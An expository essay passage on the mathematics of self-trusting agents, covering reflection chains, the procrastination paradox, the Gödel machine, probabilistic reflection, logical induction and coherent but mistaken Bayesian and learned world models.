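One repair gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 now be ZFC, let T1 be ZFC plus reflection for ZFC, and let each further theory add reflection for the one before. All of these theories are consistent if ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal is consistent. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses ZFC and cannot approve another successor by this argument.

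The chain ends at ZFC, because an agent that uses ZFC has no theory left in the chain to trust. The agent also loses some of its mathematical knowledge with each rewrite. For example, T1 proves that ZFC is consistent, and ZFC does not. Designers can postpone the end by starting with a higher-numbered theory, but they cannot avoid it. Numbering the theories with infinite ordinals would not help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

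### Trust about what never happens

Fallenstein's own chain runs in the other direction and never ends. It resembles the guarded chain, except that each theory asserts only that the next is consistent:

```
Tn = PA + "if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then Tn+1 is consistent"
```

Again PA can check the condition for each particular n, so each Tn proves Con(Tn+1). If ZFC is consistent, these theories are all consistent too, and Fallenstein proves it as follows:

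1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the first number that codes a contradiction in it. Then Tn has the same theorems as PA, Tn−1 the same as PA + Con(PA), and so on down to T0. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
2. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T0 is consistent", or equivalently "if T0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
3. Now suppose that T0 really were inconsistent. ZFC would prove this, because it is a true Σ1 statement, and would then prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.
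4. So T0 is consistent. It proves Con(T1), and every Π1 theorem of a consistent theory is true, so T1 is consistent too. The same step carries the result along the whole chain.

These theories are also sound. Each adds only one axiom to PA, and that axiom is true because the next theory is consistent.

Each theory Tn in this chain proves that Tn+1 is consistent and that a consistent extension of PA has no false Π1 theorems, so Tn proves that every Π1 theorem of Tn+1 is true. An agent with such a theory can therefore approve an unlimited series of successors if its goal is a Π1 statement. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming that a finite computation can determine whether the world still exists at any given time.

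Fallenstein's agents can rely on their successors' proofs that something bad never happens, but not on their proofs that something good eventually will. For example, "Some later agent presses the button" is a Σ1 statement, so an agent cannot rely on a successor's proof of it.

The chain is useful because an agent that uses T0 can justify a successor that uses T1, but not one that uses T0 itself, even though T0 proves everything that the later theories prove. Successors lose little strength by using the later theories. T0 proves Con(T1), which T1 does not, but the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of strength, stop decreasing after finitely many steps because ordinals cannot decrease forever. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories have the same ordinal as PA.

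### Which chains can exist

Logicians had studied such descending chains before anyone applied them to AI. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* records a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. A program can list a sequence of sound theories extending PA, each of which proves that the next is consistent. But the theorem also shows that no program can list a sequence of consistent theories extending PA for which PA proves the general statement "every theory in the sequence proves that the next is consistent".

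Fallenstein's chain is an example of the first half. The second half does not apply to it, because PA proves only the individual cases, not the general statement. Fallenstein notes that if PA proved the general statement, a Löbian argument would make T0 inconsistent.

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, looked at stronger forms of trust. One of their theorems is that no program can list a sequence of Σ2-sound theories in which each proves that the next is Σ2-sound. (The theories must extend BΣ1, a weak fragment of PA.) The proof turns on the second incompleteness theorem:

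1. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists, and suppose that D is true. Let the sequence be T0, T1, T2 and so on.
2. "For every n from 1 on, there is a proof in Tn that Tn+1 is Σ2-sound" is a true Π2 statement. T0 is Σ2-sound, so it stays consistent when we add this statement.
3. T0 also proves that T1 is Σ2-sound. Together with the added statement, this gives a sequence of the required kind that starts at T1. So T0 + D is consistent, and since T0 extends BΣ1, BΣ1 + D is consistent as well.
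4. BΣ1 + D can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency. It is therefore inconsistent, which means that D is false.

Fallenstein's theories are Σ2-sound, since everything they prove is true. They are compatible with the theorem because each proves only that the next is consistent, not that it is Σ2-sound. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) uses the theorem to help explain why the theories that mathematicians actually use seem never to form descending chains. Pakhomov and Walsh prove a broader result for theories that also cover sets of numbers. With a sufficiently strong form of soundness, no endless descending chain exists, whether or not a program can list it.

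Σ1-soundness lies between the two. The proof above doesn't work for it, because adding a true Π2 statement to a Σ1-sound theory may make the theory inconsistent. The proof would work if some simple formula limited the length of each theory's proofs that the next is trustworthy, because the statement in step 2 would then be Π1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's guard has such a limit, since checking whether n codes a contradiction takes a predictable amount of work. So their theories had to have false Σ1 theorems.

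Without such a limit, a program can list a chain of Σ1-sound theories in which each proves that the next is Σ1-sound. One construction in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* replaces the guard with a condition that is harder to verify. The condition is that every Σ1 statement with a proof of code at most n in a certain stronger theory is true. Verifying this for a given n requires running programs until they halt, and no simple formula gives the time needed in advance.

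Button-pressing agents with these theories could each prove that a later agent will press the button. Because the theories are Σ1-sound, a later agent would press it, so the agents would be right to trust each other. Premise 4 of the paradox must then be false. Again and again, some agent's search ends before it finds the argument for waiting, and that agent presses the button.

| What each theory proves about the next | How it comes to prove this | What follows |
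|---|---|---|
| whatever it proves is true | by an axiom without a guard | all the theories are inconsistent, as Stiennon shows |
| whatever it proves is true | by a guard that PA can check quickly for each n | the theories can be consistent, but have false Σ1 theorems |
| it is consistent | by the same guard | all the theories can be sound, as in the chain of Fallenstein |
| it is Σ1-sound | by a guard with no simple limit on the time needed | all the theories can be Σ1-sound |
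| it is Σ2-sound | in any way, if a program lists the chain | the theories cannot all be Σ2-sound, as Pakhomov and Walsh show |

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* also finds chains of Σ2-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Σ2-sound. But their definitions use conditions that no program can confirm, so an agent could not use such a chain to choose its successors.

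### Deadlines, discounting and real agents

The button problem matters even though no real agent will have infinitely many successors, because a finite future removes the paradox only if the agents can recognise their last opportunity. Suppose that the world ends at time 1,000 and none of the agents knows this. The agent at time 1,000 wrongly assumes that it will have a successor, follows the usual argument and leaves the button alone. It helps to build into the rule a deadline or some other quantity that must go down each time an agent waits and cannot go down forever.

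Another reply is that agents should care about delay. Fallenstein and Soares show how this fits with Fallenstein's chain. Let the agent receive a utility between 0 and 1 at each time step, and multiply the utility at step t by a discount factor, such that all the factors add up to a finite total. With the factors 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is 1, and everything after the tenth step contributes at most 1/1,024. The target theorem now compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to a statement about finite ones:

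```
for all M and N:
   discounted utility of the proposed action up to step M
   + the most that could still come after step M
   ≥ discounted utility of the fallback action up to step N
```

If the utilities, the discount factors and their total are computable rational numbers, a finite calculation settles each case, so the whole statement is Π1. An agent with one of Fallenstein's theories can then trust its successor's proofs of target theorems. Fallenstein and Soares say this leads to a result like their earlier one about approving successors, but they omit the details. Discounting also removes the incentive to procrastinate. With the factors above, pressing the button one step later halves its value, so an agent with a sound theory cannot prove that waiting is just as good.

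The same result holds whenever utility is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it. Whether utility should be continuous is a question about values. Continuity implies that, for some large number of years, a flourishing civilisation that lasted that long and then died out would be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Someone who rejects this can't avoid the problem by discounting.

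The example is artificial, and Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They expect self-improving systems to use it for reasoning about program code, where very high confidence is both valuable and possible. They also point out that a system built on probabilities instead of proofs fell into almost the same paradox. The difficulty is therefore probably not limited to formal proofs, but this doesn't show that a practical system would put off a task forever. The paradox is best read as a test of proposed rules for trusting successors. A rule that leaves the button unpressed fails that test, because people see at once that somebody has to press it and that waiting gains nothing.

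### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to continue as the same kind of agent. The Gödel machine is somewhat more realistic than their model, partly because it doesn't divide time into large steps. Its proof guarantees an improvement only if its axioms are true, including those about its hardware and surroundings. If a false axiom implies that a bad rewrite is an improvement, the machine can find a valid proof and make the change.

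The Löbian obstacle also applies to a Gödel machine. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot use the general argument to approve a successor with the same theory. It could approve successors with weaker theories, but would then face the limit on rewrites described above.

A Gödel machine also has to prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. If its theory were inconsistent, then by carrying on it might find a proof that exploited the inconsistency and happened to recommend the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove its theory consistent. Fallenstein and Soares therefore conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than carrying on.

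Some recent systems use testing instead of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that modifies its own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks. Such a system needs no reflection principle, because a test result is a bounded claim that the system can check by running the program. But it learns only how each version did on the tasks it tried. A version that passes every test may still do badly on other tasks, or make worse changes when it modifies the code itself.

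### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

Other researchers still seek a general guarantee but don't require an agent to prove its actions good. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

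These results need assumptions about what the agent knows of its future choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if that knowledge is imperfect. One of Demski and colleagues' assumptions is the special case in which the error in that knowledge is zero. With a larger error, the agent may prefer to modify itself, but its expected gain from doing so is at most the error. The error would therefore not be a permanent obstacle if it shrank to zero as the agent learned. But it has to shrink uniformly across the self-modifications available to the agent, because each of them may change what the agent observes next. The agent therefore no longer has to prove that its successor's theory is sound, but it does have to predict its successor's choices accurately.

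## Coherent probabilities that settle on falsehoods

An agent that reasons with probabilities does not have to accept or reject ¬Con(PA). It can give the sentence a probability and revise that probability as it learns more. Coherence, the usual requirement on such probabilities, generalises consistency and permits the same kind of error, even though an agent that is only 90% sure of something allows that it could be wrong.

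### A lottery over complete theories

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define coherence for a function P that gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent with respect to a theory T if it meets two conditions:

1. If T proves A, then P(A) = 1.
2. If T proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

It follows that P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1, and that a sentence is never more probable than one it provably implies.

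Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that every coherent P corresponds to a probability distribution over the complete consistent theories that extend T. P(A) is the probability that a theory drawn from this distribution contains A. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that if T is PA, a coherent P expresses uncertainty about which model of PA is the true natural numbers. The only sound complete extension of PA is the set of all true sentences. The others hold only in nonstandard models, and coherence allows P to give them any weight.

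Suppose an agent gives weight 0.8 to a complete extension of PA + Con(PA) and weight 0.2 to a complete extension of U, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA). Its beliefs about the program that searches PA for a contradiction are then:

```
P(the program halts on day 1)      = 0
P(the program halts by day 1,000)  = 0
P(the program halts by day n)      = 0    for every n
P(the program halts eventually)    = 0.2
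```

The agent values the ticket at 20 because of the 100 it pays when the program halts, so it will pay the price of 10 every day, just as the agent that reasoned with U did. It will not learn from its losses either. To take account of evidence E, a Bayesian agent replaces P(A) with P(A and E)/P(E). The agent gave "The program is still running on day 1,000" probability 1 from the start, so conditioning on it changes none of the agent's other probabilities.

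### What a bookmaker can guarantee

The best-known argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns betting. Suppose an agent will buy or sell, at a price of P(A), a ticket that pays 1 if A is true. The Dutch book theorem states that if the agent's prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. For example, an agent that gives 0.2 to "the program halts" and 0.9 to "the program never halts" will pay 1.10 for the two tickets. Exactly one of them pays 1, so the agent is certain to lose 0.10. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

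The agent with weights 0.8 and 0.2 is therefore safe from Dutch books, yet it pays 0.20 for a ticket that will never pay anything. Under the converse Dutch book theorem, a loss is guaranteed only if the agent loses in every way the axioms allow the sentences to turn out, and the ticket pays in a complete extension of U. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out more generally that the converse fails if a loss also counts as sure when it follows from a known truth. Anyone who gives a known truth a probability below 1 is open to such a loss.

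Stronger axioms could require probability 1 for every necessary truth, but the agent would then have to be right about every sentence of arithmetic, which no program can do. With the weaker axioms, a bookmaker can find a Dutch book by comparing the agent's prices with one another and with the theorems of T. But to profit from the 0.20 ticket, the bookmaker has to know something about PA that T does not prove.

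The argument has weaknesses even as a case for coherence. An agent can refuse to bet, and, as Alan Hájek emphasises, incoherent prices also allow a set of bets that would guarantee the agent a net gain. An agent that must bet on a long formula, and has no idea whether it is a logical truth, might also reasonably give it a probability of 0.5, which is incoherent if the formula is a logical truth.

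Coherence allows some very odd predictions. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* examines a coherent prior that Abram Demski had proposed, based on a process that picks sentences at random, favouring short ones, and accepts each unless it contradicts those already accepted. Suppose there are 10^100 numbered claims that the axioms don't settle, and the agent learns that exactly 90% of them are true. One would expect it to give each claim a probability of about 0.9, but those with short descriptions get about 0.5, because the process reaches them early, when it is still in effect tossing a fair coin. The agent confidently expects these claims to depart from the trend only because they are easy to write down.

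### The Gaifman condition

The agent with the 0.2 ticket gives probability 1 to every instance of a general claim ("the program is still running on day n") but only 0.8 to the claim itself. Gaifman proposed a condition that excludes this:

```
P(every n has A) = the limit, as k grows, of P(0 has A, and 1 has A, ..., and k has A)
```

Let A be the property of not coding a proof of a contradiction in PA. PA proves every finite conjunction of instances of A, so each conjunction has probability 1, and the condition requires P(Con(PA)) = 1.

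This is the counterpart of ω-consistency. If P violates the condition for some property, the lottery gives positive probability to theories that are ω-inconsistent because they contain every instance of the general claim and also its denial. If P satisfies the condition for every property that arithmetic can express, the lottery picks an ω-consistent theory with probability 1. The only complete ω-consistent theory is the set of all true sentences, so the only coherent distribution over the sentences of arithmetic that satisfies the whole condition gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines that distribution, so no program can compute it or even approach it in the limit.

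*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, nevertheless advocates the condition for a richer language suited to knowledge about the world as well as mathematics. The condition is attractive because a reasoner ought to become more confident in a generalisation as it confirms more instances.

### Sawin and Demski's theorem

A more modest proposal applies the condition only to computable tests, and then requires every true Π1 sentence, such as "this program never halts", to get probability 1 in the limit. Will Sawin and Demski studied this proposal in July 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, they proved that any computable process that converges on all the true Π1 sentences and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily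 low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

A diagonal argument gives a result of this kind. Suppose that, for each sentence A, a program produces estimates M1(A), M2(A), M3(A) and so on, which converge to P(A). Suppose also that P(A) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence A. The argument needs only a small part of coherence, namely that P(A) + P(B) is at most 1 if PA proves that A and B are not both true. By the diagonal lemma, there is a Π2 sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "for every k above 0, there is an n larger than k such that Mn(S) is below 1/k".

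1. Suppose that S is false. Then for some k, all the estimates of S after the kth are at least 1/k, so P(S) is at least 1/k.
2. "All the estimates of S after the kth are at least 1/k" is then a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. PA proves that it is incompatible with S, so P(S) = 0. This contradicts step 1.
3. So S is true. The estimates of S therefore fall below 1/k at some stage after the kth, for every k. Since they converge, P(S) = 0.

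The agent has corrected its error about programs that never halt, but it now gives probability 0 to a true sentence with one more quantifier. Requiring more coherence doesn't help. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *Logical Induction* (2016) that no computable process can both converge to a fully coherent distribution and become certain of every true Π1 sentence.

In a reply to Laurent (2013) in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a discussion thread about Hutter's approach, Demski reported that the workshop had judged the Gaifman condition "probably a bad idea". Whether it is depends on the agent's purpose. An agent that only needs to know which programs run forever might accept some wrong answers about Π2 claims. But an agent that supervises a server would want to get Π2 claims such as "every request gets a reply" right, so it may do better to remain unsure about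 some true Π1 sentences.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Tarski's theorem prevents a language from defining truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a language could describe its own probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They add a symbol for P to the language and require, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

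```
if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1
```

An agent that satisfies the probabilistic reflection principle knows each of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but need not know them exactly. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post that presents the result, shows why this gap matters, using a sentence W that is equivalent to "P(W) is less than 0.3". If P(W) were less than 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were more than 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so P(W) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) is exactly 0.3. The agent is then certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but assigns a 30% probability to P(W) being very slightly below 0.3. A fixed-point theorem shows that some coherent P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once, but it doesn't provide a way to compute one.

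Any such P violates the Gaifman condition. For every n, the agent is certain that P(W) is greater than 0.3 − 1/n. But the single statement "P(W) is greater than 0.3 − 1/n for every n" means that P(W) is at least 0.3, which is the denial of W and so has probability 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is assigned to theories in which P(W) is below 0.3 by less than any ordinary fraction. As with the truth predicate in McGee's theorem, letting a reasoner describe its own beliefs leads to a form of ω-inconsistency.

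The agent must also be wrong about itself. Let R be the statement "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle", and let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1".

1. R implies that P(G) = 1, because if P(G) were lower, the principle would make the agent certain of G, and P(G) would be 1 after all. So R implies not-G.
2. Suppose that P(R) is above 0. Then P(not-G) is above 0 too, so P(G) is less than 1. By the principle, the agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1, which makes P(G) equal to 1. This is a contradiction.

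So P(R) = 0, even though R is true. If the agent is certain that it is coherent, it must also be certain that the principle fails for it in at least one case. Its designers cannot strengthen the agent by having it condition on R, because it cannot condition on a sentence of probability 0.

### The unpressed button again

Christiano's approach was meant to help with the Löbian obstacle, but the procrastination paradox still arises in it. Suppose the agents at times 0, 1, 2 and so on all use the same P, which satisfies the reflection principle. Let Ln be the sentence "some agent after time n presses the button". The agent at time n presses the button if P(Ln) is less than 0.99, and otherwise does not press it.

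1. Suppose that P(L5) is less than 0.99. Since L6 implies L5, P(L6) is also less than 0.99.
2. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to the claim that P(L6) is less than 0.99, and hence to the claim that the agent at time 6 presses the button.
3. P(L5) is therefore 1, which contradicts step 1.

The same argument works for every time, so every Ln has a probability of at least 0.99. Nobody ever presses the button, and all these sentences are false.

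The reflective oracle, a related construction, has the same problem. It answers questions about the probability that a program outputs 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold in the question, the oracle may answer at random, which keeps liar-like programs from producing a contradiction. Suppose each agent must press the button if the oracle puts the chance of a later press below 1, and is otherwise free to press or not. Let Bn be a program that outputs 1 if the agent at time n presses, and otherwise calls Bn+1 and copies its output. If Bn had a probability below 1 of outputting 1, then so would Bn+1. The agent at time n would then have to press, so Bn would certainly output 1, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore give every Bn probability 1, and no agent is obliged to press. If none does, the calls go on forever without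 reaching a press that would justify those probabilities, so the base case is missing, as in the original paradox.

A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a further problem, like the one where an agent takes $5 instead of $10. Here G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.1", so P(G) is 0.1. One action pays $5. The other pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth $9 on average. But a coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle can assign a probability near 1 to the agent taking the $5, and a probability above 0.5 to G conditional on the agent not taking it. Under that condition, the expected payoff of the other action is below $5, so an agent that compares its actions using these conditional probabilities takes the $5. The comment concludes that coherence and reflection together are not enough to pick out a P that an agent should act on.

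### Logical induction

Nobody can compute a coherent P for PA, since it would have to give probability 1 to every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask what a computable reasoner should believe along the way. Their answer weakens the Dutch book requirement, and works as follows:

1. A deductive process publishes the theorems of a theory T, some each day.
2. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, at which it will buy or sell shares that are worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise.
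3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that produces its trades for day n in a time limited by some polynomial in n.
4. Each day, one calculates what the trader's holdings would be worth under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.
5. The trader exploits the reasoner if, over all the days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.

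The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. Suppose a reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever. A trader who buys a share every day risks only the money spent before the theorem appears and then makes 0.50 a day, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor for every theory T. The algorithm combines the possible traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader would not trade. The prices of any logical inductor converge, and if T is consistent, the limit is coherent. The inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but T cannot prove this in general. For large n, the inductor gives a probability near 1 by day n to the claim that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take far longer. If it finds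 no pattern in some very late digits of π, it gives each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7. These results are about the long run, and the paper warns that convergence may be extremely slow.

### What the traders cannot punish

Some of the strongest results limit the inductor's bias. If T decides every sentence in an easily generated sequence, and the average difference between the inductor's probabilities and the sentences' truth values converges, it converges to 0. The same holds for any subsequence that can be picked out efficiently, even by using the inductor's own probabilities. But these theorems define a sentence's "truth value" as 1 if T proves it and 0 if T doesn't. This makes no difference when T is sound, but if T is consistent and unsound, a false sentence that T proves counts as true.

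For every positive integer n, U proves the sentence "the search for a contradiction in PA halts, but only after step n", because it proves both that the search halts and that it hasn't halted by step n. An inductor over U therefore learns to give the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n. Its record is excellent by the standard of the unbiasedness theorem, although every one of these sentences is false.

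One can also build this inductor from an inductor over a sound theory. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence consistent with its theory gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. Conditioning an inductor over PA on ¬Con(PA) therefore gives an inductor over U. Conditioning it on Con(PA) instead gives an inductor over a sound theory, and both results satisfy the logical induction criterion.

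No trader can exploit the difference. Suppose an inductor over PA keeps the price of ¬Con(PA) near 0.20, and a trader who knows PA is consistent sells one share every day. After 1,000 days, the trader has collected about 200 and will never have to pay anything out. But PA never rules out ¬Con(PA), and if that sentence were true, the trader would owe 1,000 and be about 800 in debt. This potential debt grows without limit, so the trader doesn't count as exploiting the inductor. The trader does even worse against an inductor over U, because the deductive process will eventually publish ¬Con(PA) as a theorem. The criterion can't test soundness because it values shares by what T has not yet excluded rather than by what is true.

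An inductor over PA still has advantages over the agent that assumed U. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the inductor's limiting probability for it is strictly between 0 and 1, which Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. So the inductor never becomes certain of ¬Con(PA), and it can take on Con(PA) as a new axiom whenever someone supplies it. It never becomes certain of Con(PA) either, however many instances it checks. Given Sawin and Demski's theorem, remaining uncertain may be better.

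The inductor also comes to assign high probability to limited statements of its theory's consistency. For a fast-growing computable function f, each claim of the form "no proof of at most f(n) symbols in PA ends in a contradiction" is true and bounded, so PA proves it, although checking it directly could take longer than the age of the universe. Because the claims are short and easy to generate, the inductor gives the nth one a probability near 1 by day n. The same reasoning applies to longer searches in stronger theories, so an inductor over PA also comes to assign low probability to a contradiction in ZFC within any such limit.

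An inductor over V, the theory PA + ¬Con(ZFC), also learns to expect no contradiction in ZFC among proofs of up to f(n) symbols, for any such f, but it remains certain that a contradiction exists. As with the ticket buyer, the false belief mainly affects bets without a deadline.

### Bayesians who expect to succeed

In the cases so far, the agent has had no data that bear on its mistake. Bayesian statistics offers a more hopeful picture, in which evidence eventually overcomes a poor starting point. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) examines the best-known theorem behind this picture, which Joseph Doob published in 1953. Suppose an agent watches an endless series of coin tosses and updates its probability for a hypothesis H about the whole series. Suppose also that its probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually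 exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Doob's theorem then implies that, with probability 1, the agent's probability for H converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false.

Philip Dawid proved a similar theorem about forecasts in 1982. Suppose a coherent forecaster states a probability of rain each day and learns each evening whether it rained. Regardless of skill, the forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. For example, the forecaster must be certain that it will rain on 70% of the days for which the forecast is 70%.

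The probability in both theorems is the agent's own. Doob's theorem allows the agent to fail on some series of tosses, provided that the agent gave those series a total probability of 0. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who gives the same probability to any two records that differ only in the order of the tosses. This agent is certain from the start that the proportion of heads will converge to some limit. Suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails 10 times, heads 100 times, tails 1,000 times and so on. The proportion of heads swings between about 9% and 91% forever. But no finite record rules out later convergence, so the agent still gives convergence a probability of 1.

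Gong and colleagues call such a series deceptive because the agent becomes or remains certain of something false. They prove that if the agent gives every finite record positive probability, deceptive series exist for every hypothesis that has prior probability 1 but is false of at least one possible series. The agent cannot notice the error, because certainty about a falsehood feels the same as certainty about a truth.

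Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that Doob's theorem makes Bayesians immodest, because it obliges them to dismiss failures that may be typical in a topological sense. In the coin example, suppose two players take turns adding any finite number of tosses to the record. By alternating long enough runs of heads and tails, one player can keep the proportion of heads swinging forever, whatever the other does. Topologists call a set comeager if a player can in this way force the series into it. The agent must give probability 0 to its own failure even when the series on which it fails form a comeager set.

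Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Bayesians don't have to accept countable additivity. Without it, an agent can give its own failure a positive probability, even a probability of 1. If an agent is certain of everything U proves, its probabilities aren't countably additive, because it gives probability 0 to the program halting on each particular day and probability 1 to it halting on some day. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2019) developed Elga's reply by describing agents with a property they call reasonable modesty, which means giving positive probability to every comeager set of failures.

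Gong and colleagues answer that these agents are not modest in any useful sense. Some of their failures are deceptive, and where every series leads the agent either to the truth or to certainty of a falsehood, it ends up acting with complete confidence in both cases. The positive probability it initially gave to failure makes no difference to what it then does. The reply seems right about Elga's remedy, since a doubt that never affects a decision offers little protection. But it doesn't restore the guarantee that Belot questioned, because countably additive agents can also meet deceptive series, even though they are certain that they won't. A learner whose prior excludes the truth can be just as sure that it will eventually succeed.

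A consistent theory that contains PA never proves its own consistency, whether or not its axioms are true. A countably additive Bayesian always gives probability 1 to its own eventual success, even if its prior is bad. So neither result distinguishes a reliable reasoner from an unreliable one. The Bayesian passes because its test concerns only coin tosses, and its own prior determines which series of tosses count as negligible. If its language could also describe its own probability function P, and P satisfied the reflection principle, P would have to give probability 0 to the true statement that P is coherent and satisfies that principle.

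## Learned world models that are coherent and wrong

A world model is a component that predicts what will happen next, often given the agent's actions. Most current ones are neural networks trained on recordings of a game, a robot or some other system. Unlike a theory of arithmetic, a learned model has no axioms and proves no theorems, so Gödel's results do not apply to it directly. Observation can also refute it. If it is wrong about where a ball will be in two seconds, anyone who watches the ball will find out. By contrast, the ticket buyer who reasoned in PA + ¬Con(PA) was right about every bounded claim, so it never saw anything unexpected.

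As in logic, agreement among the parts of a world model does not guarantee that the model is accurate. We call a world model coherent if all its predictions could be true together in some possible world. For example, a map of an invented island is coherent if its distances add up and its rivers run downhill. An agent may find that its model is incoherent by comparing the model's predictions with one another, but a coherent model of the wrong world passes that test. Only observation can correct such a model, and it sometimes fails to do so.

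### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Suppose that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. An agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 99% of the time. It gives them equal probability at first and updates by Bayes' rule after each toss. In the long run, it becomes certain of the hypothesis with the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This quantity measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probability the hypothesis gives to the outcomes, on average, than the true chances do. For a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of q, it is

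```
0.7 × ln(0.7/q) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/(1 − q))
```

The divergence is 0.18 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.78 for the 99% hypothesis, so the agent settles on 40%, even though 99% is slightly closer to the true 70%. The 99% hypothesis has the larger divergence because it assigns each tail a probability of only 1 in 100. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds in favour of 40% are more than 10^25 to 1. The agent is sure that tails is more likely than heads, and it loses 0.40 on average each time it bets 1 on tails at even odds.

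Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a Bayesian's probabilities when every hypothesis is false. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that they concentrate around the hypotheses with the least divergence from the truth in a much wider class of problems. Berk also showed that the probabilities need not converge. For example, suppose an agent tossing a fair coin considers only two chances of heads, 25% and 75%. Each head triples the odds in favor of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. The lead of heads over tails keeps swinging arbitrarily far in both directions, so the agent alternates forever between near-certainty that the chance is 25% and near-certainty that it is 75%.

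The agent that settled on 40% had plenty of evidence against its belief. If the belief were true, the chance of 70 or more heads in 100 tosses would be less than one in ten million. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the agent cannot tell from its final probabilities that both fit badly. To find that out, it would have to compare the number of heads it expected with the number it saw, which is not part of Bayesian updating.

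### Choices that avoid the evidence

A false belief can also fit all of an agent's data if the agent's own choices determine what data it gets. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, analysed this situation in game theory. In such an equilibrium, each player acts optimally given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but may be wrong about how the others would respond to moves nobody makes. For example, a shopkeeper who wrongly expects any price cut to start a price war will never cut prices, and so will never learn otherwise. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combined this idea with Berk's. Their agents hold the best-fitting belief among those they consider possible, where the fit depends on the data their own strategies generate.

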